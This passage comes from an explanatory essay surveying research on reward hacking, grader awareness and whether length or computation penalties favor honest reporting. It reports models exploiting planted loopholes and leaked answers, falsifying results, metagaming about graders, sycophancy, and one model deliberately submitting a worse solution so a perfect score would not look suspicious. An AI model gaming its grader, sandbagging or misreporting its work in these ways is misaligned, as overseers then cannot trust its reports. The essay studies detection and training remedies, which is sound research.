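3. At each cut they insert a marker that ends the reasoning and opens the answer, so the model has to answer at once. In math they sample five answers per cut.
4. They plot the average reward against the percentage of reasoning the model had, and take the area under the curve.

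Suppose a model earns average rewards of 0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.5 and 1 after 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100% of its reasoning. The area under its reward curve is about 0.34. A model that earns 0.8, 0.9, 0.9, 1 and 1 at the same points has an area of about 0.93, so it needed very little of its reasoning.

To produce models that take shortcuts, Wang and colleagues trained several Qwen2.5 models (1.5 to 14 billion parameters) and a Llama model with reinforcement learning, planting one loophole at a time.

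| Task | Leaked answer | Flawed grader |
|---|---|---|
| Math problems | The correct answer stands before the question, like a problem number | Accepts any negative number |
| Programming problems | The prompt includes a solution and tells the model not to use it | Accepts any program containing the word "else" |

To find out which responses relied on a loophole, they replaced the leaked answer with a wrong one, or scored the response with a grader that didn't have the flaw. They then compared TRACE with a monitor, a larger language model that reads the reasoning for signs of cheating. They scored both methods by F1, which has a maximum of 1 and combines the share of flagged responses that relied on a loophole with the share of all loophole responses that the method flagged.

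In one test on a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on leaked answers, TRACE scored close to 1.0 in math, while the monitor leveled off near 0.7. In code, TRACE held at about 0.6 and the monitor stayed below 0.1. When only about a quarter of the math training data contained leaked answers, the model still learned to use them, and TRACE still rose above 0.8. Overall, Wang and colleagues report that TRACE beat their strongest monitors by more than 65% in math and more than 30% in code.

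The models that took shortcuts needed less of their reasoning but didn't write less of it. During training, the length of the reasoning changed in much the same way whether or not a loophole was available, except that the smallest model with the flawed code grader stopped writing any reasoning at all. For the others, the reduced need shows only when somebody cuts the reasoning short, so a penalty on length would have had unneeded reasoning to remove.

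Some shortcuts involved extra writing. One problem asked how many carrots a horse could earn by jumping around a chessboard. The model calculated a profit of two carrots, then said the maximum was zero, the leaked answer, and gave a reason that contradicted its arithmetic. When the researchers removed the leaked answer, the model no longer changed its result. In another case, a model trained with the grader that accepted negative numbers calculated 22 and then answered −22. Models trained this way already gave negative numbers when forced to answer early, so the adjustment didn't depend on finishing the task, even though the written reasoning makes it look like a final step added for the grader.

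### Confidence before the reasoning

TRACE needs a grader to score each early answer. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When Confidence Rises Too Early*, instead measure how settled the model is on an answer, whatever the answer is. After each step of the reasoning they force an answer, look at the probabilities the model gives to the answer's first token, and compute

C = Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

where pᵢ is the probability of the i-th possible token. C is zero when one token has all the probability, and becomes more negative as the probability spreads out. With logarithms to base 2, a split of 99% to 1% gives about −0.08, while four equally likely tokens give −2. As with TRACE, the researchers then take the area under the curve, so a model that commits early scores high.

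They tested three models with three or four billion parameters, two from the Qwen family and one Llama, in three settings:

- **Professor's hint.** The prompt says that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is such-and-such, and gives the correct answer. The model has had no special training.
- **Leaked answer.** The correct answer appears without comment at the start of the prompt, and the model has trained on questions like this.
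- **Flawed grader.** During training, the grader also accepted any multiple of five in math, or any answer containing the digit 2 in code.

The table gives the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen shortcut response scores higher than a randomly chosen faithful one. Guessing would give 0.5.

| Setting | Math, range over three models | Code, range over three models |
|---|---|---|
| Professor's hint | 0.78–0.83 | 0.64–0.71 |
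| Leaked answer | 0.86–0.94 | 0.69–0.77 |
| Flawed grader | 0.90–0.95 | 0.70–0.77 |

The method did about as well as TRACE in math, scored a 7.1% higher F1 on average in code, and ran about 15 times faster. GPT-4o, used as a monitor to read the reasoning, generally did worse than both. For the code questions, models had to understand and execute short programs. Zhang and colleagues think shortcuts were harder to detect there because the answers are longer.

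Early commitment was least distinctive with the professor's hint, the setting most like a user stating an opinion. That may be because following a professor leaves more room to reconsider than copying a number does. It may also be because the models in that setting hadn't practiced the shortcut in training.

### Shortcuts that researchers planted

Both teams built the loopholes they later detected and trained models on them until the models earned more reward than honestly trained ones. The experiments are good evidence that models take an easy route to approval when one exists in training. They don't measure how often ordinary training contains such routes, so they can't show that approval is usually easier to get than the truth. Wang and colleagues say that real loopholes are likely to be subtler than theirs.

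The detection methods would also miss the kind of model that early alignment researchers had in mind. Suppose a model spends 2,000 tokens on the safe dose, then 500 on what the grader will check, and then changes the dose. The approved answer appears only at the end, so TRACE would give the response a low score and classify it as honest work. A high F1 on planted shortcuts therefore doesn't measure how common these longer responses are.

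The comparison has another weakness. In the two settings with hints, Zhang and colleagues count a response as a shortcut if the model gets the question right with the hint and wrong without it. The model couldn't solve those questions honestly, just as Claude 3.5 Haiku couldn't compute the cosine. Some of the models may have lost an ability they once had, since the ones trained on leaked answers failed when the researchers removed or falsified the hint. Either way, these results compare an answer the model could read off the page with one it couldn't produce, rather than two methods it could have used.

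Wang and colleagues varied how much work a loophole takes. For example, they wrote the answer 12 as 3 × 3 + 3, and they used hints that took up to three steps to decode. The models took longer to learn to use the harder hints, but in every case they ended up with nearly the full reward. With the harder hints, they also began to write out the decoding in their reasoning, where the monitor could detect it. But three steps of arithmetic are still much less work than a hard competition problem, so the experiment doesn't test a loophole that takes more work than the task.

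### Copying an answer and predicting a grader

A model needs no information about the grader to copy a leaked answer, because the answer is correct and any competent grader would accept it. When Wang and colleagues replaced the leaked answer with a wrong number, the trained model relied on that too and failed, which suggests that it had learned to copy whatever came before the question.

A flawed grader is a slightly different case. Training has stored in the model's parameters something equivalent to "negative numbers pass," a fact about how the grader goes wrong. We could call this an error model, but it is a single rule that applies to every question, so the model never has to predict how the grader will react to a particular answer. It is an extreme version of the cue policy, one of the four policies compared earlier, that takes almost no computation and always works.

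Zhang and colleagues have some evidence on whether models can make that prediction. For one confidence measure, they asked the model, partway through its reasoning, whether its answer would pass the grader. A model that exploits a loophole because it predicts the grader should be especially confident about shortcut answers, since those do pass. But with the flawed grader, this measure hardly separated shortcut from faithful responses (AUROC 0.47 in math and 0.57 in code). With leaked answers, the AUROC was 0.44 in math and 0.26 in code, so the models tended to be less confident about answers that were sure to pass.

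Zhang and colleagues suspect that the models are hiding their confidence. A simpler explanation is that the models write multiples of five out of habit, without modeling the grader's preference for them. But models' reports of their own confidence are often unreliable, so they only weakly support the simpler explanation.

### Models that write about their graders

Larger models trained on a wide range of tasks do sometimes reason about graders at length. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, a post on OpenAI's alignment research blog, call this metagaming, a tabletop gaming term for using knowledge from outside the game to choose a move. They studied versions of OpenAI's o3 from a period of reinforcement learning meant to make it more capable, before any safety training. In their examples, the model reasons about whether hidden tests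 will run after it submits its code, whether anyone can check a claim, and whether another language model will judge how believable its answer is.

This reasoning became more common as training went on, in tests of both alignment and ability, but it didn't always make the reasoning longer. In one test, which pressures the model to falsify a log of measurements, the share of responses that mentioned graders or oversight rose steadily while the total number of reasoning tokens stayed roughly constant. Thinking about the grader apparently replaced other thinking, so a token count wouldn't have shown it as extra.

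It also isn't clear that the reasoning helped the model. In a test where the model could give a safety board false copies of its survey answers, it reasoned about oversight more and more, but its rate of misbehavior ended close to where it started. Schoen and Nitishinskaya point out that a model can reason about a grader and still be wrong about what the grader rewards. In that case, modeling the evaluator uses tokens without improving the score, and a penalty on computation should discourage it.

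The amount of metagaming varies greatly between tasks. In a test built around an impossible programming task, about 62% of responses contained it late in this training. A comment in the forum discussion of *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* reports that in another test, only one of about a hundred variants drew extensive reasoning about grading. Metagaming is rare in ordinary use. In samples of recent traffic, reviewers confirmed it in about 0.01% of internal conversations with OpenAI's coding assistant and 0.03% of ChatGPT's turns. *Models may behave differently in graded episodes* questions whether the published transcripts show metagaming.

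Written reasoning alone can't show whether a model's thoughts about a grader affect what it does. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, a joint project of Apollo Research and OpenAI, tested this by changing what models believe about graders. They count a model as reward-seeking only to the extent that it represents the grader and acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards, so a habit that happens to score well doesn't count.

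They made two copies of a model and trained each on thousands of invented documents, such as memos, news articles and style guides. In one copy's documents, the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership values honesty. In the other copy's documents, the preferences are reversed. The documents describe only what each party wants, never how an AI behaves, so the model can't simply imitate them. The researchers then gave both copies the same task and compared how often each did what its grader supposedly rewards:

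gap = logit R(grader wants f, leadership doesn't) − logit R(leadership wants f, grader doesn't)

R is how often the model does f. The logit is the logarithm of the odds, and using it keeps the measure from flattening out near 0 or 100%. A positive gap means the model follows the grader.

In one task, the model had promised to be honest and could finish only by breaking the promise. A version of o3 from late in its capabilities training broke the promise 87% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded finishing, and 9% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For an earlier version, the rates were 40% and 24%. The gap in log-odds (using natural logarithms) grew from about 0.7 in the earlier version to 4.2 in the later one.

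The late version of o3 adapted to a grader with different preferences, which a model acting only from habit wouldn't do. Over training, the models also became more likely to side with the grader on neutral matters, such as which kind of quotation marks to use in code.

Training on loopholes may also produce more than a habit. Højmark and colleagues tested a version of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b that developers had trained to cheat on tests. It shifted toward the grader's supposed preference by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. That model is many times larger than the ones TRACE examined, so we should be careful about assuming that every model that learns a loophole learns only a habit.

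These results show that some models use a representation of the grader, but not how much work this takes. Training on the invented documents had already stored the grader's preference in the model's parameters, so the model only had to recall it. Much of this recall may happen without any writing. On tests designed to bring out reward-seeking, two versions of o3 mentioned the grader in 30 to 32% of responses and took actions aimed at the grader in 39 to 42%, so at least 7% of responses contained such an action without mentioning the grader.

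### Grader awareness without words

Anthropic's system cards, the reports it publishes with its models, describe more direct signs of unwritten reasoning about graders. For Claude Mythos 5, released in June 2026, researchers used a tool that translates a model's internal activity into sentences. They applied it to 50 random tokens from each of many coding episodes in training, then judged whether the sentences showed awareness of a grader. The tool's sentences sometimes contain made-up details, so the researchers checked the results with a second method that compares internal activity directly.

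The researchers often found this awareness of being graded in some training environments, especially those where another model judges Claude's behavior. The written text almost never mentioned it. Mostly the model seemed to represent only that its work would be graded, but sometimes it also seemed to represent how the grader would interpret a particular action. Both kinds of awareness became more common as training went on. The researchers studied a different version from the one released, and they warn that the final model may differ.

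The researchers then suppressed the internal patterns associated with grader awareness. The model became less likely to flag small decisions as judgment calls, to advertise its own good conduct, and to announce that it had followed the user's instructions. Its reward for behavior also fell, so the awareness had been raising that reward. It solved the programming problems in largely the same way as before.

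Here the model fairly clearly does the task and also models its evaluator, as the original argument assumed. But the modeling takes no extra written reasoning, so a length penalty wouldn't affect it. The model also showed little awareness of a grader in records of internal use outside training, so this awareness seems to depend on something in the training environments that indicates a grader is present.

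Other models show similar signs. Højmark and colleagues cite an estimate from Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.8 that about 5% of sampled training episodes contained internal signs of grader awareness, even though neither the prompt nor the model mentioned grading. Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that written awareness of the grader was more common in coding environments than in alignment ones. The same model successfully cheated in training at or near the lowest rate of any recent Claude model, so noticing the grader doesn't by itself make a model exploit it.

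### Which evaluators take work to predict?

Satisfying the grader takes the least work when the answers have leaked, because the model can copy them and ignore the evaluator. It takes more work if the model also has to hide that it has the answers. Højmark and colleagues mention a case from an Anthropic system card in which a model had obtained the correct answers without permission, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score might look suspicious.

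Satisfying human raters probably takes relatively little written reasoning, at least when they judge the kind of answer people have always judged. Pretraining and earlier ratings should have taught a model enough to answer the rater who has two minutes without first writing anything about her, though her less obvious mistakes could still take some working out at first. Neither TRACE nor the early-commitment method has been tested with human raters, so this conclusion rests on the evidence about pretraining and sycophancy.

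Unfamiliar automatic graders can take the most work. A model can't learn from human writing which hidden tests a particular grading program will run, or which phrase a particular judging model rewards, so it has to guess, write out possibilities, or investigate. In August 2026 METR, which evaluates AI models, reported that agents involved in a July security incident seemed to act mainly to find out how a scorer worked. This kind of effort has little to do with the task and can easily exceed the effort the task itself takes.

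In the earlier comparison of policies, e, the computation the error model needs, is large when the grader is unfamiliar. With the numbers used there, increasing e from 15 units to 60 raises the μ at which the adjusting policy overtakes the honest policy from 1.5 to 6. The cue policy still wins when μ is below 1, provided the grader responds to surface cues the model already knows.

But an unfamiliar grader becomes familiar if developers keep using it. The models in the TRACE experiments had no reason at first to expect that negative numbers would pass, and after training they produced them from the first few lines of their reasoning. If a program with unknown rules scored the answers about the fifth drug, a model might at first write pages about what the program checks. After enough scored answers, it could write what passes without working that out, and would need to guess again only if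 the developers changed the program.

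## Does training charge for computation, and could it be made to favor honesty?

The comparison of the four policies assumed that training trades computation against rejected answers at some rate, μ. Ordinary training has no such rate. It adjusts a model's parameters to improve the score, so if computation doesn't affect the score, a policy gains nothing directly by using less of it.

Every layer runs in a forward pass, so a model can't save computation there either, and any penalty for modeling the rater has to be indirect. For example, attention heads that track the rater can't also be used for pharmacology, so the answers may get worse and the score may fall. This matters only if the model doesn't have enough capacity for both.

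The order in which training finds solutions also penalizes computation indirectly. Gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts the parameters, moves in small steps and strengthens whatever already improves the score a little. Giving the leaflet dose can help as soon as the model does it occasionally, while a five-stage calculation may not help until all five stages roughly work. Once the model gets a nearly perfect score by habitually giving the leaflet dose, the calculation can improve the score very little. Training therefore favors procedures that are quick to learn, which aren't always the ones that require the least computation.

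Carlsmith calls the amount of waste that training tolerates "slack." With enough slack, the 0.1% of computation he estimated for scheming could matter less than how much written reasoning developers allow the model, or how early they stop training.

A rough calculation supports him. Suppose losing 0.1% of its computation lowers a model's approval rate from 90% to 89.9%. Telling these rates apart at two standard errors would take about 720,000 rated answers from each version of the model. Gradient descent doesn't run a statistical test, but the same noise affects its updates. Slack also means that training won't remove a small error model to save room if adjusting for the rater's mistakes takes almost no computation.

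### Are the layers full?

In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) skipped the layers of Llama 3.1 70B one at a time and measured how much the later computation changed. Skipping a layer in the first half changed it a lot, while skipping one in the second half changed it much less and had almost no effect on how the model processed later tokens. The late layers still mattered for predicting the next token. They seem to adjust its probabilities rather than produce intermediate results that other layers build on.

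Csordás and colleagues also tested whether harder problems use more layers. They averaged the layer numbers, weighting each layer by its influence on later tokens. This average should rise if harder problems need a longer chain of steps, but it didn't rise with the difficulty of math problems or with the number of facts that had to be combined to answer a question. They conclude that these models process everything with "a fixed circuit on a fixed computation budget". Small models they trained from scratch on math did use more depth for later steps, so the pattern may come partly from how language models are usually trained.

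Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025), in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, seem to disagree. They used an improved version of the logit lens on four models with up to eight billion parameters, and found that easy predictions form earlier. The models predicted punctuation and words like "the" correctly in early to middle layers, and nouns and verbs in later ones. When the answer was "New York City", the first word needed more layers than the other two.

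These findings are compatible because Gupta and colleagues measured when a prediction becomes readable, while Csordás and colleagues measured which layers affect later computation. A word may be settled by layer 10 of 32, but the other 22 layers still run.

If a model settles on an answer early, its remaining layers could adjust that answer for the rater without displacing much other computation. Late layers build so little on one another that they may not be able to support a long chain of reasoning about the rater, but they might be able to check for one familiar mistake. Competition for layers therefore seems to discourage small adjustments only weakly, at least in these models. Csordás and colleagues ran most of their tests on only ten or twenty problems at a time, and none of the models is close in size to today's largest.

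### Charging for written reasoning

Written reasoning is different, because every extra token takes another forward pass and developers pay for it. Many now reduce the reward when a model reasons at length. Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*, compared three such methods by training models with four to eight billion parameters on 2,223 competition math problems.

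One method, the group length penalty, has the model write several responses to the same problem and compares their lengths:

λ = 0.5 − (length − shortest) / (longest − shortest)

A correct response receives a reward of 1 + βλ, where β sets the strength of the penalty. An incorrect response receives βλ if λ is negative and zero otherwise, so short incorrect responses get no bonus for brevity. If the shortest response has 1,000 tokens and the longest 5,000, a correct response of 2,000 tokens has a λ of 0.25 and receives 1 + 0.25β.

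This penalty shortened the reasoning of Qwen3-8B by 65% and that of Qwen3-4B by 75%. *Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently* (2025) cut tokens by up to half on its training problems while keeping the model's original accuracy, though lighter penalties gave higher accuracy. NVIDIA's *DLER* (2025) reports cutting output by over 70% just by truncating long responses, after other problems in the training were fixed. So these models could do without a good deal of their reasoning.

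With such a penalty, training does have something like μ. Suppose a rater's verdict replaces the stored math answer, and the units of computation in the earlier comparison are tokens. The cue policy then writes 5 units, the honest policy 20, and the policy that adjusts the truth for the rater 35, with 25, 10 and 0 misses per hundred. If each group contains all three kinds of response, the average rewards are:

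| Policy | β = 0.1 | β = 0.3 | β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cues only | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.94 |
| Honest | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Truth plus error model | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.75 |

Honesty scores highest of the three when β is between 0.2 and 0.4. If the error model takes 3 units instead of 15, no value of β makes honesty score highest. A developer who knew all these quantities could choose β well, but one who knew where the rater goes wrong could just correct the ratings.

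The other two methods in the comparison penalize different things. ThinkPrune cuts off every response at a fixed number of tokens and grades the result. Like the maximum-step penalty described earlier, it doesn't penalize thinking about the rater on easy questions, but the group penalty does.

The third method, L1, puts a target length in the prompt and penalizes any difference from it:

reward = correct − α × |target − length|

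A model that finishes in 800 tokens when the target is 3,000 loses as much reward as one that runs 2,200 tokens over. It could earn more by using the remaining tokens to think about its grader. This penalty lets developers control length, but it isn't a speed prior because it doesn't always favor using fewer tokens.

### Do length penalties reduce rater-pleasing?

Lewis-Lim and colleagues tested their models on two kinds of misleading cue. In one test, the model helped a user make a decision while the prompt or a tool revealed the user's preferences, sometimes only through emails or browsing history. In the other, it answered medical questions that came with a false claim, for instance that most of the user's colleagues favored a particular wrong answer. A second model then read the reasoning and judged whether the cue had changed the answer.

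The shortened reasoning still mostly revealed the cue's influence, except under very heavy compression. The researchers point out that a model may need only one sentence to admit a user's suggestion influenced it. But a model can admit this and still give the wrong answer. The training problems also had known answers and no user opinions, so the penalty never affected a choice between honesty and approval.

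A direct test would train copies of a model on verdicts from raters who make known mistakes, vary the strength of the length penalty between copies, and count how often each copy gives a wrong answer that the raters approve. Nobody seems to have published such a test, and the closest evidence is mixed.

In one case, a length penalty helped by keeping answers shorter. *Zero Reinforcement Learning Towards General Domains* (2025) reports that without the penalty, models wrote longer and longer answers while their reasoning stayed about the same length. The paper attributes this to reward hacking, because longer answers scored better. Padding is a way of pleasing the evaluator that does take extra tokens, so we should expect a length penalty to reduce it.

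Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, found that a penalty can also replace one such habit with another. They trained Llama 3.2 3B using a reward model that imitates human preferences, and subtracted λ points for every hundred tokens in the answer:

reward = reward model's score − λ × (tokens / 100)

With λ at 4 or 8, the answers got shorter as intended, but the model also became overconfident and less accurate on open-ended trivia questions. Its accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change. With λ at zero, neither confidence nor accuracy changed, so the penalty caused the change, not preference training alone.

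This fits the prediction that a heavier penalty favors surface cues, since a confident tone takes few tokens. Alternatively, the model may drop phrases like "I'm not certain, but" simply to save tokens. Either way, the rater with two minutes would get a shorter, more confident answer that is more likely to be wrong. However, this penalty applied to the answer, and a penalty on reasoning could work differently.

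Without a penalty, the length of reasoning doesn't predict sycophancy well either. *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026) measured both in models that work with images and text. The correlation was weak, and its sign varied across models and conditions. If agreeing with the user reliably took more reasoning, or less, the correlation should have been more consistent.

### What does training pick when the labels are wrong?

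Experiments with faulty labels show more directly which policy training finds, though none of the early ones charged for computation. In 2023, Burns and colleagues at OpenAI fine-tuned strong pretrained models on labels from much weaker ones, as a stand-in for people supervising a model more capable than they are. They measured how much of the difference between the two models this recovered:

gap recovered = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

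Here the ceiling is the strong model's accuracy after training on correct labels. If the supervisor gets 60% right, the ceiling is 90% and the strong model reaches 75%, it has recovered half the gap. GPT-4 recovered about half the gap on language tasks with a supervisor at the level of GPT-2. It was more accurate than its supervisor because it didn't copy all the supervisor's mistakes. When the researchers also rewarded it for sticking to its own confident answers, it recovered nearly 80%.

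When the gap between the student and supervisor models was large, students trained for longer began to copy the supervisor's errors, sometimes before they had seen all the data once. This fits the idea that an error model is extra, since the students learned the task first and the errors later. But an error model that takes longer to learn doesn't necessarily take more computation to run.

Charikar and colleagues made the connection more precise in 2024. They proved that, in a simplified setting with squared error, the student's error is lower than its supervisor's by at least the amount by which the student fails to fit the supervisor's labels. If the supervisor's error is 0.30 and the student's answers differ from the labels by 0.12, the student's error is at most 0.18. The result doesn't guarantee any improvement for a student that can reproduce every label.

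It therefore matters which mistakes a model can easily represent. Burns and colleagues warned that a strong model may find human errors easier to imitate than a small model's errors, because pretraining contains so much human writing. Their weakest results also came from the task closest to rating, predicting which chatbot answers people prefer, where the students usually recovered only about 10% of the gap.

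In 2024, Wen and colleagues trained models with human feedback on reading questions and programming problems, then gave people three to ten minutes to judge each answer. Training raised approval without making the models better at the tasks. People also accepted wrong answers more often, by about 24 percentage points on the reading questions and 18 on the programs. Some programs became harder to read but still passed the simple tests that people were likely to try.

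The student in Burns's experiments copied labels on questions with a fixed set of answers. Wen's models could try many different texts and keep producing the kinds that people approved, which is much closer to how developers train chatbots. Like the orchids described earlier, a model trained that way can find what works without predicting anyone's mistakes.

### Changing the questions and the raters

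Christiano and colleagues hoped that harder training questions would favor the translator. For most chatbot questions, making the problem harder has the opposite effect. If working out the drug interactions takes 60 units instead of 20 and reading the surface cues still takes 5, μ must be about 3.7 instead of 1 for the honest policy to beat the cue policy.

Harder questions might help more when a model has to report on its own work. If someone asks a coding agent which tests failed before it changed the code, it can answer honestly by looking up its record of the results. A false answer would have to be consistent with the files, the timestamps and the agent's earlier messages. This resembles Carlsmith's comparison to a murderer who needs an alibi. Harder questions only help in this way if the rater sometimes checks those records.

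Raters can also make cues less reliable, without spending more time, by checking unpredictably. Five drugs form ten pairs. If the rater always looks up the fifth drug, the model only has to be right about the four pairs that include it. Suppose instead that the answer must state how every pair interacts, and she looks up one pair at random. If a skipped pair leads to a false statement a third of the time, each pair the model skips adds about 3.3 misses per hundred answers.

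At μ = 1.2, avoiding those misses is worth about 4 units of computation. If all ten pairs take 20 units, checking one takes 2, so the honest work is worthwhile for every pair. At μ = 0.5, avoiding them is worth only about 1.7 units, so the model does better by skipping the work. Random checks therefore help honesty most when the penalty on computation is light.

Carlsmith lists ways to make the extra reasoning harder for schemers. Developers could put models under time pressure, limit their computation, or make them plan in writing that people can read. They could also build traps that take more thought to recognize. He warns that some of these measures come close to using less capable models. That would reduce scheming, but a model with too little computation to work through the pharmacology may rely on cues instead.

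### Checking answers against one another

A rater can also compare answers to different questions. Suppose she asks about two patients who are identical except that one has weak kidneys. A model that always gives the leaflet dose will recommend the same dose for both. She may not know the right dose for either patient, but she can tell that at least one of the answers is probably wrong.

Christiano and colleagues propose the same kind of check for the diamond, in which people compare two nearly identical situations, one where a thief's tampering is obvious and one where it is invisible. The human simulator, which reports what a person would conclude from the footage, would indicate tampering only in the first. It computes the most convincing answer to each question separately, so its answers may be inconsistent. Making them consistent would require it to account for what else people might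 ask, and the number of possible combinations grows exponentially.

They compare this to a result in complexity theory about provers with a great deal of computing power, who try to convince a checker with little that something is true. A single prover can work out the most convincing thing to say using a manageable amount of memory. Two provers who can't communicate have a harder problem. They can agree on a plan beforehand, but neither knows what the checker has asked the other, so a lie has to hold up under every combination of questions. In general, the provers can't find such a lie even in exponential time, so telling the truth is the best policy for a much wider class of problems than with one prover.

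However, a dishonest reporter can try to give answers that merely pass the consistency checks, which Christiano and colleagues call the "look consistent game". They suspect that some way of cheating always exists, because otherwise the checks would be enough to determine the truth. The computation needed to cheat may depend mainly on what people can check, so it needn't grow with the size of the predictor. If the predictor is big enough, cheating could then take less computation than translating the predictor's conclusions. In the drug example, a model could halve the dose whenever the patient has weak kidneys, which would pass the comparison with the healthy patient but be wrong for many drugs. Christiano and colleagues describe their argument as far from watertight.

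The Alignment Research Center later offered prizes for other ideas and received 197 proposals. Its *ELK prize results* describes several that rely on some form of consistency. One would penalize a reporter whose answers change abruptly when the world changes only slightly. Suppose a thief puts a screen showing the diamond in front of the camera, a little faster on each attempt. On the tenth attempt, the screen goes up between two frames, so nobody can see it happen. A simulator's answer suddenly switches from stolen to safe, while a translator's answer hardly changes.

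A slight change is hard to define. If the predictor stores its knowledge as sentences, adding the word "not" changes its internal state very little but reverses the meaning. An honest translator would then have to change its answer abruptly, so the penalty would count against it.

Some facts also have no connection to anything else people ask about. The prize report gives the example of what is happening on the dark side of the moon, about which a reporter can make up almost anything without contradicting itself. Developers can leave out irrelevant questions like that one. But when a thief may have tampered with the cameras, people most want to know whether the thief did, and the footage can be consistent with either answer.

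Consistency checks may also conflict with penalties on reasoning. Lewis-Lim and colleagues asked their models each question ten times and found that shorter reasoning often made the answers less stable. Before the penalty, Olmo3-7B predicted diabetes for every patient whose glucose was in the diabetic range and for only 1% of the other patients. After L1 training, with a target of 1,000 tokens, it predicted diabetes in 91% of samples for patients with diabetic glucose, about half for those with prediabetic glucose, and a quarter for those with normal glucose.

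A rater comparing two of these answers could mistake random variation for dishonesty. Asking each question several times would help to tell the two apart, but it takes more computation. However, the penalties made answers more consistent on some other tasks, including one about bank customers.

### Lookup tables and circuit size

A very strong penalty on computation also favors lookup tables, as Hubinger pointed out in *Musings on the Speed Prior*. A model that stored all the answers wouldn't have to reason about the rater or about medicine, but it would fail on any question the table didn't cover.

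A circuit can find any entry in the pharmacy's table of drug interactions in about 43 steps by halving the part left to search at each step, far fewer steps than an expert needs to work out the answer. A commenter on Hubinger's post points out that searching a table isn't always the fastest method. A circuit can tell whether a binary number is odd by reading only its last digit, however many numbers a table would contain. Hubinger replies that realistic tasks are rarely that simple.

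Today's models can't store a table that large, so a length penalty is more likely to produce a partial table, with the model memorizing common combinations and guessing the rest.

Hubinger considers circuit size the best answer to this objection. A circuit's size is the number of gates, or elementary operations, it contains. The table needs only 43 steps, but it has to store trillions of answers, so its circuit is enormous. A penalty on size counts against the table without a separate penalty on description length, so developers don't have to balance two penalties. Hubinger admits he has no particular reason to expect that circuit size will strike the balance honesty needs, or that it won't.

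He also gives evidence that penalizing size could make models worse. In experiments on double descent, performance on new data is especially poor when a network is only just big enough to fit its training data, and improves again as the network grows. Choosing the smallest network that fits would therefore select one that performs poorly on new data. This objection doesn't apply to depth in the same way, because networks with very different ratios of width to depth perform about equally well. But a penalty on depth alone again favors lookup tables.

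The consistent circuit prior combines circuit size with the consistency checks. It considers only reporters whose answers are consistent with each other, and gives more weight to those with fewer gates. The consistency requirement can only make the simulator bigger, but the increase may be small. The simulator could imitate people wherever they can judge the answer, and use a simple, consistent invented world for everything else. If the translator's dictionary has more gates than this whole simulator, the prior still favors the simulator.

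One refinement also penalizes a reporter for whatever it leaves unspecified about the predictor. The translator reveals a lot about the predictor, as a dictionary does about a language, while the simulator reveals little more than that the predictor contains a model of people. Suppose the translator has 1,200 gates, the simulator 500 and the predictor 1,000, of which 200 represent people. The plain circuit prior favors the simulator. The refinement adds the predictor's other 800 gates to the simulator's count, bringing it to 1,300, so the translator wins. A translator with 1,500 gates would still lose.

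No standard training method applies either prior. Training doesn't change the number of parameters in a network, so developers would first have to find out which parameters the reporter needs and count only those in the penalty.
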